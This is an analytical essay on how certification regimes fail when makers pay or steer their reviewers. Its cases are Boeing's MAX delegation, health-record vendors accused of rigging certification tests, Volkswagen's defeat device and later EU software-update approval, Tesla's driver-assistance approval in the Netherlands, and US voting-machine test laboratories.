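Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, at the height of MAX certification, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part. Among respondents, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group had encountered it more than once. Twenty-nine percent were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving as representatives while also working as Boeing's technical experts.

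The managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which made the schedule hard to forget. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that competitive pressure never took priority over safety, and pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure. That figure is not very reassuring, because 29% feared what would happen if they did. However, the survey recorded perceptions, so it cannot be used to determine how often pressure changed a technical finding.

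The two roles also conflicted outside the MAX program. The Senate Commerce Committee described a worker named Kucera who had to test engines for the FAA while preparing the same engines to pass.

The pressure continued after the crashes. In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA sent Boeing letters of investigation about possible undue pressure, according to Claims Journal (2020). HeraldNet's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* reports that 35% of the Boeing employees in an FAA survey between May and July 2021 raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence. Ian Won, who then ran the FAA office overseeing Boeing, wrote that the company strongly influenced the appointment and management of the unit's members, which left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence", according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

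Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reports that a later survey that Boeing commissioned found fewer concerns, although nearly a quarter of the employees still believed that pointing out safety problems would lead to retaliation. The surveys asked different questions, so the fall from 39% to 35% to about 25% is only weak evidence of improvement.

### The case for delegation and the 2020 reform

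The best argument for delegation is that the people who know most about a new aircraft work for the company that designed it. To match their knowledge, a regulator would have to hire many of the same specialists and keep them up to date on every project. It would also need enough of them to review a very large number of drawings, tests and parts without delaying every aircraft for years. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* calls the use of employees for certification work nearly universal in manufacturing.

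Defenders of delegation can also point to aviation's safety record. The House Transportation Committee itself called two crashes of a new model within five months extraordinary, given how much safer flying had become over the previous two decades. American manufacturers' employees did certification work throughout that period, so it is hard to argue that delegation always leads to unsafe aircraft. But pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also affect safety, so the record cannot show that delegation helped, or that the FAA delegated the right things.

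Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. From 2022, the FAA must approve each member of a manufacturer's unit. The Act also makes it illegal for the manufacturer's supervisors to interfere with the members' work. Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA must review a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond before it delegates findings about certain critical features.

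The disclosure rule would have covered MCAS and made it an offence to withhold the redesign. The rule on interference is harder to enforce, because a manager can discourage an employee without leaving a record. The manufacturer also still pays the representatives.

### Money, careers and information

Gujarat is the clearest example of capture through money. Plants could buy a favourable report for less than an honest one cost, and when they lost control over hiring and paying auditors, the auditors reported many more violations. The Pollution Control Board also depended on the auditors for information, but it had its own inspectors as well.

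The representatives at Boeing faced pressure mainly over their careers. Their salaries did not depend on what they found, but Boeing decided their postings and prospects. An employee who falls out with a manager may have to find a new job, whereas an outside auditor who loses a client may have a dozen others.

The hope of a later job in the industry can also influence officials. The House Transportation Committee documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including one over lightning protection on the 787. A manager might do this in hope of a future job, to avoid a quarrel with a powerful company, or because the specialists seemed wrong, and one cannot tell which from the decision alone.

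The MAX also shows more clearly how reviewers depend on the firm's information. An FAA official with no interest in pleasing Boeing could still have approved removing MCAS from the manual in March 2016, because that official did not know how powerful the system had just become. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had a similar problem when they relied on documents that PIP had written. Changing who pays the reviewer does not solve this problem. The reviewer needs either a right to the firm's information or, like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, a way to take its own measurements. The FAA first analyzed MCAS in detail in January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash.

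## Health-record software written to pass its certification test

A maker that knows exactly what a test will contain can mislead even a reviewer with no stake in the result. US prosecutors alleged that three companies did this to get their electronic health record software certified without meeting the criteria. Doctors use this software to keep patients' histories, order tests and write prescriptions. eClinicalWorks settled in 2017 for $155 million, Greenway Health in 2019 for $57.25 million and NextGen Healthcare in 2023 for $31 million.

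No court ruled on whether the companies were liable. In its settlement announcements, the government describes the claims as allegations only and includes no reply from the companies.

### Why the certificate was worth money

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009 offered payments to doctors and hospitals that adopted electronic records. To qualify, they had to use certified software and meet targets for using it, such as giving patients a written summary after a visit. A company without a certificate would therefore have had trouble selling its software to anyone who wanted the payments.

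The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the certification criteria in successive editions. A developer had to pass tests at an accredited testing laboratory and then obtain a certificate from an accredited certification body, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor NextGen Healthcare Inc. to Pay $31 Million*. Separating the two jobs makes it harder for one careless or compromised reviewer to let a product through. This separation helps less against a doctored test, because the certification body relies on the laboratory's results.

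The laboratories worked from published test scripts, which list the tester's steps and what the software should produce at each one. Publishing the scripts keeps the laboratories consistent, but it also lets developers see which examples will come up. A tester cannot try every drug a doctor might prescribe, so a script includes only a few, and the tester assumes that the software handles the rest in the same way.

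### Three ways to pass

One criterion required the software to be able to retrieve any standardized drug code from a complete database. These codes identify a medicine in the same way in every computer system. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, eClinicalWorks instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its program. A tester following the script would have seen correct results for all 16, even though the software could not look up any other code.

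The government also said that the same product did not accurately log what users did, and that in some situations it did not reliably record orders for scans or check whether drugs interacted. It also did not meet the requirements for moving patients' data to another company's software, which made it harder for a dissatisfied practice to switch.

Greenway's product, Prime Suite, lacked the standard clinical vocabulary that the 2014 edition of the criteria required. The company altered the software it used in the test run to make the certifier believe the vocabulary was there, according to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $57.25 Million*.

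An earlier version of Greenway's Prime Suite, certified under the 2011 criteria, miscalculated the share of visits after which patients received a summary. The government also alleged that Greenway knew about the error but chose not to correct it so that its customers would keep qualifying for payments.

NextGen relied on an auxiliary product designed only to perform the test scripts, according to the Justice Department. The software that customers received could not record vital signs, translate data into the required vocabularies or create complete clinical summaries. The certification programme allowed a record system to depend on other software components, but the developer had to identify them.

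The government also accused all three companies of paying customers to recommend their products. NextGen gave credits, often worth as much as $10,000, to customers whose recommendation led to a sale. A medical practice that distrusted the certificate and asked colleagues for advice might therefore have asked someone with a financial reason to praise the software. The settlements also covered these payments, so the settlement amounts do not show how much the companies paid for the alleged test cheating alone.

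### How the cases came to light

In its announcements, the government does not credit any testing laboratory or certification body with discovering the problem. It says the certifiers were deceived, as the French criminal courts found that PIP had deceived TÜV Rheinland.

A laboratory could have followed its script perfectly and still missed what eClinicalWorks allegedly did. The script had 16 codes to try, and the software returned all 16. A tester would have found the fault only by trying a drug outside the script, and the correct results gave no reason to do so.

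Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for New York City's Division of Health Care Access and Improvement, sued eClinicalWorks under the False Claims Act. The Act penalises people who cause others to make false claims for federal money, and it lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The government's theory was that eClinicalWorks had caused such claims, because medical practices applied for subsidies using a certificate the software did not deserve. Delaney received about $30 million, nearly a fifth of the settlement.

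Toby Markowitz and Elizabeth Ringold, health care professionals at a facility that used NextGen's software, sued that company in the same way and received $5.58 million. The certification criteria at issue were the 2014 edition, their case number dates from 2018, and the settlement came in 2023. A certificate obtained by deception can evidently go unchallenged for years, even when people use the product every day.

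The Justice Department names no whistleblower in the Greenway case, but it credits the FBI's Atlanta office with significant help. The US attorney's office in Vermont worked on all three cases and had resolved five investigations of record-software companies by 2023. The office's lawyers may have had a better idea of what to look for after the eClinicalWorks case.

Rewards for whistleblowers reverse the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. Delaney earned far more from exposing a violation than most technicians earn in a lifetime. But rewards work only if someone notices the fault and is willing to spend years on a lawsuit, and the Act applies only where federal money is involved.

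### Illustration: a hidden test

Suppose the full database holds 10,000 drug codes (an invented round number) and a product contains only the 16 in the published script. It passes the script with certainty. If the laboratory instead draws one code at random on the day of the test, the product passes with probability 16/10,000, or 0.16%. With five independent draws, the probability is

0.0016⁵ ≈ 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁴

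or about 1 in 10¹⁴.

In such a test, the laboratory needs to keep secret only which codes it will draw. It can publish the full list of 10,000 codes, the procedure and the pass mark, so developers still know what to build. Connecting the database then becomes the easiest way to pass.

Random draws are much less likely to expose the gaps in a product that is nearly complete. The table gives the probability that a product passes when it must answer every draw correctly.

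| Codes in the product | 1 draw | 5 draws | 50 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.16% | about 1 in 10¹⁴ | practically zero |
| 5,000 | 50% | 3% | practically zero |
| 9,000 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 9,900 | 99% | 95% | 61% |

The laboratory would need 299 draws to reduce the last product's chance of passing to below 5%. That many draws would be tedious by hand but easy to automate. The laboratory would also have to decide whether all codes count equally. A missing code for a common blood-pressure drug will affect more patients than a missing code for a drug that doctors prescribe twice a year. Drawing codes in proportion to their use would catch the common omission sooner.

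### What random draws would miss

NextGen's alleged method would defeat a random test. If the auxiliary product contained the full database, it would pass on five draws or 5,000, and customers would still receive software without the database. Greenway's altered test-run software poses the same problem. Random questions test only the program in the laboratory, which may not be the one the maker sells. They also fail against software that detects a test and changes its behaviour, as Volkswagen's did.

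A laboratory could deal with the substitution by testing a copy taken from a customer's computers, much as the stricter European route for smoke alarms adds tests on samples from the factory or warehouse. It could also compute a digital fingerprint of the files it tested, a short number that changes if anyone alters them, and compare it with the fingerprint of an installed copy. But every legitimate patch changes the fingerprint too, so after a few updates a mismatch would show only that the software had changed, and somebody would have to work out whether the change mattered.

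Occasional faults are also hard to catch with a few random tests. The government said eClinicalWorks' software failed to record scan orders reliably "in certain situations". If a product lost one order in 1,000 (again an invented figure), five random test orders would all go through 99.5% of the time. Finding a fault like that takes either very many tests or a record of what happens when doctors use the product.

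### Checks on software already in use

The first remedies applied only to the companies that had settled. eClinicalWorks had to hire an independent organisation to assess its software quality controls and report to the HHS inspector general twice a year for five years. It also had to warn customers promptly about safety problems, give them free updated versions and let them move their data to a competitor without penalty. Greenway accepted similar terms.

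For other developers, the programme relies on surveillance by the certification bodies, which has to allow for changes in standards as well as in products. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), the part of HHS that runs the programme, approves corrections to standards. Starting 90 days after approval, new products must include the corrections to pass testing. A product already certified has 18 months before a missing correction counts against it in surveillance, according to ONC. For one version of a guide to exchanging patient data, the dates are 13 August 2026 for testing and 15 November 2027 for surveillance. Developers need time to update thousands of installations, but in the 15 months between those dates a certified product in a clinic can lack a correction that a new product must have.

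A broader repair came with a 2020 rule that required developers to test their certified products in real use every year. ONC's *Real World Testing* explains that the tests were meant to show that products exchange data and work properly in real settings, not only in a laboratory. Each developer published a plan by 15 December and the results by 15 March of the year after the tests. Both went on a public list of certified products, where customers and competitors could read them.

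Testing in real use would make an auxiliary product harder to hide, because the customer's installation would have to perform the functions being tested. But the developers designed the tests and reported the results themselves. A company willing to rig a laboratory test might also falsify its own report, as PIP falsified its gel records.

The requirement also did not cover some of the functions in the government's allegations. It applied to more than 20 criteria, including electronic prescribing, transfers of care between providers and reports to public health authorities. ONC does not list audit logs or drug-interaction checks among them, so a developer could meet the requirement without testing either in a working clinic.

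On 30 June 2025 the agency announced that it would stop enforcing most of the requirement to reduce the burden on developers. Developers no longer had to submit plans for 2026, and only those with products certified for certain data interfaces still had to report their 2025 results.

### What the 2026 rule leaves of real-use testing

In December 2025 the agency proposed a much larger cut to the certification programme, in a rule known as HTI-5. It would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven, according to AHIMA (2025), an association for people who manage health information. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39 intact, according to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human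 Services*, a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Despite the retreat, the final rule still removed most of real-use testing. Developers no longer have to file annual plans, and they report results only for two groups of interfaces, according to Gayed's analysis for investors, *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (2026). One group lets other software request patient data from the record system. The other handles prior authorization, the approval an insurer gives before it agrees to pay for a treatment. This closely follows the proposal, which limited full reporting to four criteria, all for such interfaces, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

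Electronic prescribing was on the old list but is not in either group. A developer whose software could retrieve only a few drug codes would therefore no longer have to publish full results on how prescribing works in its customers' clinics. The remaining tests might still reveal the missing codes if they affect data the software sends through an interface.

The final rule also weakens a laboratory check. Gayed reports that developers must still design certain functions to reduce the risk of user error, but they can now attest that they have done so instead of submitting the finished design for laboratory testing. A false attestation could help prosecutors later, because it is a clear statement that they can hold the company to, but it does not help a clinic find the fault beforehand.

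HTI-5 also removes requirements for predictive tools, which use patient data to estimate things such as who is likely to become seriously ill. An earlier rule made developers show clinicians how they had trained and validated these tools. It also subjected developers to certification audits of how they monitored drift, a loss of accuracy as patients and medical practice come to differ from the training data. The agency said that it had not seen benefits to justify the cost, and that clinicians under pressure made little use of the displays. Low use is a good reason to drop the displays but a weaker reason to drop the drift audits, which were useful even if clinicians didn't read the displays.

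### The agency's reasons and the providers' objection

The agency defends the rule mainly by citing cost and competition. In ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), it argues that fewer requirements make it cheaper to enter the market, so health care providers will have more products to choose from and developers will have more time for their customers' needs. The agency estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion, the present value of about $108 million a year forever, discounted at 7%.

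The agency also wants to rebuild certification around interfaces that use FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data. This would help with testing because an outsider can send a request to an interface and examine the reply without relying on the developer's description of the product. But an interface can return only what the system has stored, so even one that works perfectly can't supply a blood pressure reading that the software never recorded.

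The three settlements provide some support for the agency's view that the old requirements were not worth their cost, since accredited laboratories had tested all three products and outsiders seem to have detected most of the problems. But the settlements are poor evidence against real-use testing, because the certification tests at issue took place before it was required.

Providers objected most strongly to a different part of the proposal, the removal of all 13 privacy and security criteria. They warned that it would "shift burden to healthcare providers to verify the existence of the capabilities", and that developers might drop the features to save money. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to write such features into a contract. According to Gayed, the agency kept the criteria after most commenters opposed their removal. The developers'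 trade group, the EHR Association (2026), also welcomed several changes in the final rule and the agency's decision not to adopt certain proposals it had raised concerns about.

The providers' argument applies to real-use testing too. When a developer no longer publishes results for prescribing, a hospital with its own software staff can run a trial before it buys. A practice with three doctors probably won't find out whether the software works until it has trained its staff, moved its patients' records into the new system and started using it.

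## Volkswagen's emissions software and the approval of vehicle updates

Volkswagen sold diesel cars that ran the same software on the road as in the laboratory, so comparing a customer's copy with the tested one would have shown no difference. The software checked whether an emissions test was under way and cut back the pollution controls if it detected none. After the scandal, the EU changed how it approves vehicles. The new system has to deal with over-the-air software updates, which manufacturers often make long after the sale.

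### A test that a car can detect

To measure exhaust under repeatable conditions, a laboratory puts a car's driven wheels on rollers, and a driver follows a prescribed second-by-second pattern of speeds called a driving cycle. The cycle Europe used until 2017, which regulators published in full, lasted 1,180 seconds. It repeated a 195-second town section four times and ended with 400 seconds of faster driving, up to 120 km/h.

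Any car on that cycle had covered about 1 km after 195 seconds, about 4 km after 780 seconds and about 11 km at the end. A program can check for the test by comparing the car's clock and odometer with those figures. A steering wheel that stays straight for several minutes is another good sign of a test, because nobody steers a car on rollers.

Volkswagen's software detected the American emissions test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. During the test, the car ran its full emission controls. In normal driving it reduced them, and emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks, rose to as much as 40 times the standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by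 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the US regulator for vehicle emissions. American law calls such software a defeat device and bans it.

If software that detects emissions tests mistakes ordinary driving for a test, the car runs clean for a while, but if it misses a real test, the car fails. A cheating manufacturer would therefore have the software assume a test whenever the signs are mixed. However, in its 2017 plea agreement in the United States, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had suspected some cars of staying in test mode on the road and wearing out parts. The company made the detection more precise by adding the steering-wheel check, which it installed in existing cars through a software update. It told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement.

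### Three cars and a portable instrument

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the study that exposed the cars. It hired a team at West Virginia University. The team had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported the results for two Volkswagens and a BMW.

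The team fitted the cars with portable instruments that sample exhaust while the car is moving. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes how they drove set routes in California that covered a range of driving conditions, and took one car nearly 4,000 km, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers in its laboratory.

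One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today (2015). Both cars met the limit when tested on rollers in the laboratory. The BMW generally stayed within the limit on the road, which made it hard to blame the instruments or to argue that no diesel could comply outside a laboratory.

The researchers had measured a discrepancy but not seen the code behind it. Californian and federal regulators spent more than a year asking Volkswagen for an explanation. The company blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's later tests still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted the defeat device in early September 2015, and the EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. The notice covered roughly 482,000 cars in the United States,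 according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million.

### What European authorities knew

To sell a car model in the EU, a manufacturer applies to one national approval authority of its choice, and the resulting approval is valid in every member state. The manufacturer also pays a technical service, a testing laboratory that the authority has designated, to run or witness the tests. Under this auditee-pays model, the authority also has a reason to be lenient, because it may lose business to another country's authority if it makes approval difficult. Some authorities also belong to governments that want to protect a domestic car industry.

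A European Parliament committee of inquiry into the scandal reported in 2017. It found that the European Commission and national authorities had known for years that diesels polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, partly because the Commission's research centre had tested them. Yet no national authority had searched for defeat devices before the American notice. During approval, the authorities and technical services had relied on the official test cycle, which could not reveal such devices. The committee judged that several of these failures amounted to maladministration.

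Specialists knew about the gap. ICCT (2014) compiled road measurements from 15 diesel cars over 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving, and found that the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at an average of about seven times the European limit. All but one of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a Commission working group that was then preparing on-road tests.

The authorities could not treat a gap between road and laboratory emissions as proof of cheating. Hills, cold weather and hard acceleration all raise emissions, and the old test cycle was very gentle. European law also let makers reduce emission controls to protect the engine, and makers interpreted this exception broadly. But the same law banned defeat devices, and an authority could have looked for one cheaply by driving the official cycle on a test track instead of on rollers. With only three cars and a small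 budget, the university team found a discrepancy that the makers then had to explain.

### Road tests and checks on cars in use

Within days of its notice to Volkswagen, EPA told manufacturers that it was adding evaluations to look for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

The EU began requiring on-road tests for new car types in September 2017. Portable instruments measure a car's emissions during a drive of 90 to 120 minutes through towns, on country roads and on motorways. Traffic and route vary, so the test has no fixed second-by-second pattern that software could recognise. Legislators initially allowed diesels to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 mg of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, or 168 mg. From 2020 they allowed 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 mg. Carmakers had asked for time to adapt and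 for an allowance for measuring error. Critics thought the multipliers effectively weakened the limit.

Since September 2020, a new vehicle regulation has required member states to check vehicles already on the market each year, at least one for every 40,000 new registrations. The Commission can also test vehicles itself, fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle and assess how national authorities work. Makers still choose their authority and pay for approval, so the financial incentive largely remains.

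The gap between test and road emissions has narrowed a lot for nitrogen oxides. Roadside sensors have found much lower emissions from diesels approved under the on-road rules than from those approved just before. The gap remains for carbon dioxide, where the official figure still comes from the laboratory. The Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars first registered in 2021 emitted about a fifth more on the road than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times their official figures without any defeat device, mainly because owners drove them on the combustion engine more than the test assumes.

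### How an authority approves an update

Volkswagen's repair for its European cars was also a software update, and the German authority approved it. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an update that kept part of the pollution control fully effective only between 15°C and 33°C. Much of Europe is colder than 15°C for a large part of the year. The court held that this temperature window was itself a defeat device. It also held that a manufacturer could not justify a defeat device that would have to operate for most of the year, which meant the authority had approved replacing one unlawful program with another.

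Software updates now fall under UN Regulation 156, one of the common technical rules that the EU and many other countries apply to vehicles. It came into force in 2021 and works in five steps.

1. The maker applies for a certificate for its update process. The authority or a technical service checks that the maker can record its software versions, identify the cars that have them, assess the effects of an update and inform owners. The certificate lasts up to three years.
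2. The authority approves the vehicle type. The car must protect itself against tampered updates, and if an update fails, it must return to an earlier version or to a safe state.
3. The maker assigns an identification number to the software that matters for a given approval. For steering, which falls under UN Regulation 79, this is the R79SWIN. An inspector can read the number through the car's diagnostic port.
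4. Before each update, the maker judges whether it could affect an approved property and records the reasons.
5. If it could, the maker must go to the authority, which can extend the existing approval, ask for more tests or require a new approval. The software then gets a new identification number.

The identification number changes only when the maker reports a change that matters for approval, whereas a digital fingerprint changes with every patch. An inspector can therefore use the number to check quickly whether a car has the software that its approval covers. The maker must also keep a register that links each number to fingerprints of the corresponding software, so an inspector who suspects an undeclared change can compare the car's software with the register.

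The fourth step is the weak point because the manufacturer makes the first judgment, as it does under the general rules for product certifiers. Volkswagen's steering-wheel update would have required a written assessment. A company that lied to regulators about the purpose of an update would probably have lied in the assessment too, but investigators would have had a document to check.

Regulation 156 also has no equivalent of the pre-agreed change plans that the US regulator accepts for medical devices, so each relevant update needs its own decision.

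### Recalls in place of approval

The United States approves vehicle emissions in advance, which is why Volkswagen needed to cheat a test there. For safety, it relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that a vehicle meets federal standards and the regulator checks afterwards, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. Fortune (2021) reports that makers can in principle introduce anything the rules do not expressly forbid, but risk lawsuits if they go too far.

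An American carmaker can therefore release a new driving function without anyone's approval. If the function is unsafe, the main remedy is a recall, and the repair may be another update. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, and it changed the software over the air. Four months later, after more crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked.

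The regulator can also question the declaration itself. In September 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether Tesla had properly certified the Cybercab, its autonomous taxi. The agency is examining the process and technical data Tesla relied on, according to CNA's *US opens probe into Tesla self-certification of Cybercab robotaxis* (2026).

Both repairs and mistakes reach drivers faster under the American system than under the European one. Which system leads to more deaths depends on how often updates make cars safer, and there is no good estimate of that.

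### Tesla and the Dutch authority

Tesla's driver-assistance system is now a test of the European approach. The company sold it as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving. It steers, brakes and changes lanes on motorways and in towns. The driver may take both hands off the wheel but must watch the road and remains legally responsible.

RDW approved the system on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of assessment. The system did not fully comply with UN Regulation 171, the rules for driver assistance, so Tesla used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle regulation, which allows exemptions for new technology. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, the applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as current requirements demand. The approval was provisional and valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise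 it while they waited for an EU-wide vote.

Reuters later obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW, the Dutch regulator, that starting vehicle tests that month was "mission critical for our leadership" (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*). In Europe, vehicle makers pay the regulator's costs. When RDW sent an invoice for €365,000 for five months of work, Tesla called it extremely high and withheld payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the regulator might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough without an RDW inspector travelling to watch, and RDW offered to monitor part of the tests remotely.

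Five experts on autonomous vehicle regulation who read the exchanges for Reuters had concerns about RDW's impartiality, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026). RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is routine during an assessment and does not compromise its independence. RDW is partly right, since no authority can assess a complicated system without talking to the people who built it, but negotiating the amount of scrutiny with the company that pays for it is harder to defend.

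When Tesla objected to a meeting about its over-the-air update process, an RDW employee answered that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of the process. If RDW had already certified that process under Regulation 156, it had some reason not to review it again. But Tesla says the system is trained on billions of kilometres of driving data, according to Electrek (2026), and a retrained version can drive differently in ways that a list of changes does not reveal. The safety of the approved system therefore depends in large part on how well Tesla checks each new version.

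### The dispute over the safety data

Tesla's European research compared cars using the system, driven by the company's professional drivers, with all Teslas driven by ordinary owners. The sample was too small to compare crash rates, so Tesla counted events such as hard braking, sharp cornering and honking instead. Seven traffic-safety researchers examined the work for Reuters, Claims Journal reports. They found that some of these events are poor indicators of danger, and all seven said the study provided no evidence that the system prevents fatal crashes. Trained drivers also know the system better than new owners do, so the results may partly reflect differences between the drivers.

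Reuters had published similar criticism in June, and the Dutch infrastructure minister, Vincent Karremans, refused to pause or reopen the approval, according to Gore-Langton's *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority says it ran more than 1,000 tests of its own, spent over 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, and had its data experts review Tesla's statistics. It also says it cannot publish everything, because manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during approval.

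RDW's own tests answer the charge that it copied Tesla's conclusions, but they do not let outsiders judge whether the conclusion was right. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit group in Brussels, says it told ministers in a letter that no public evidence supported the claimed benefit, and urged them not to recognise the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered its questions. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC also objects that the committee voting on the exemption meets in private, although its decision will in effect set policy on hands-off driving in towns.

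Other regulators disagreed among themselves. Nordic officials asked how the system would cope with icy roads and moose, while a Danish official wrote that the cars had performed very well in Copenhagen's rush hour, according to Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology*. Just Auto reports that Estonia was worried about speeding but recognised the approval because the driver stays responsible. Holding the driver responsible determines who is liable but does not make speeding safer.

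### Changes before the vote

On 3 November 2026 RDW announced that it had approved changes that Tesla had requested. Drivers could previously set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%, and the maximum is now 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Drivers must also hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, and the system warns inattentive drivers earlier, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi).

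The authority assessed these changes before approving them, much as Regulation 156 intends. But France, Germany and other countries had pressed for the changes, and Tesla needed their votes. An update that no government has asked about gets much less attention.

Member states are due to vote on 15 December 2026. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. According to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), France, once among the most vocal critics, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour and asked Tesla for enhanced monitoring on French roads. Jakobi reports that the existing national approvals lapse after six months if the proposal fails. A dozen countries have recognised the Dutch approval, so a rejection would take a function away from drivers who already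 use it, which makes a "no" vote more awkward than it would have been in April.

### Monitoring the system on the road

RDW has increased the frequency of Tesla's reports from yearly to monthly. By mid-June, nearly 40,000 cars with the system had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. On 1 December, RDW still reported no incidents that had required it to intervene, according to NodoZone's *La RDW hace balance del FSD de Tesla en Países Bajos* (2026).

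This is reassuring about frequent, obvious faults, but it reveals little about fatal crashes, which are rare even without driver assistance. At an assumed rate of five deaths per billion kilometres, roughly what Dutch roads see, 24 million km would produce

24,000,000 × 5 / 1,000,000,000 = 0.12 deaths

A system twice as dangerous as ordinary driving would have had about a 79% chance of driving those kilometres without a death. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below five per billion km, the cars would have to drive about 600 million km without a death.

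At the pace of the first ten weeks, that would take almost five years, or less with a larger fleet. Tesla will keep changing the software in the meantime, so the kilometres would come from many versions. An authority could count each version separately, but each would then have far fewer kilometres.

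## The laboratories that test American voting machines

The maker of a federally certified American voting system has to send every change, however small, to an outside laboratory, whereas a carmaker decides for itself whether a software update matters enough to show the authority. This requirement gives outsiders much more control over voting software, but it slows updates and depends on the laboratories doing their work. Of the three laboratories that tested American voting systems in 2006, one failed to get accreditation that year and another lost it for about four months from late October 2008.

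### From application to reference build

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), which sets standards for voting systems, accredits laboratories and issues certificates. The standards are voluntary, but most states use them. A voting system includes the software that lays out the ballots, the machines that mark or scan them and the programs that add up the results.

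A laboratory needs two approvals. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) checks its technical competence against ISO/IEC 17025 through its NVLAP accreditation programme. The EAC then looks at matters such as conflicts of interest, record-keeping and financial stability.

The maker chooses an accredited laboratory and pays it directly, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements*. This is the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat, except that an American maker may not replace its laboratory at will. The EAC (2011) quoted this rule to a company that wanted to move its system to another laboratory. The rule makes it harder for a maker to leave when the results start to look bad, but the maker can still take its next system elsewhere.

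The laboratory writes a test plan, and the EAC approves it. The laboratory then reviews the source code, compares the equipment with its documentation and runs mock elections. It also compiles the reviewed source code into a reference copy of the software, called the trusted build. The EAC checks the laboratory's report and then decides whether to issue a certificate.

Election officials can compute digital fingerprints of the software on their machines and compare them with those of the trusted build. This would expose the kind of substitution that prosecutors alleged against NextGen, in which customers received different software from what the laboratory had tested. It can't expose a flaw in the code the laboratory reviewed, because the fingerprints would match.

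### Tests that neither laboratory ran

Until 2006, an association of state election directors oversaw the laboratories, mostly through volunteers. Ciber was the largest tester of voting software, and Wyle Laboratories tested hardware. When the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) took over in July 2006, it sent an assessor, Steven Freeman, to both companies' offices in Huntsville, Alabama.

Freeman (2006), in *Interim Accreditation Independent Test Authorities (ITA) Assessment Report*, describes how a small branch office did Ciber's voting work and could not follow its own quality procedures. The office had no standard test methods and either used tests the maker had developed or wrote new ones for each product. Its reports gave too little detail about the testing for a reader to tell whether Ciber had finished it. When Freeman compared them with Wyle's reports, he found tests that neither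 laboratory had run because each expected the other to run them.

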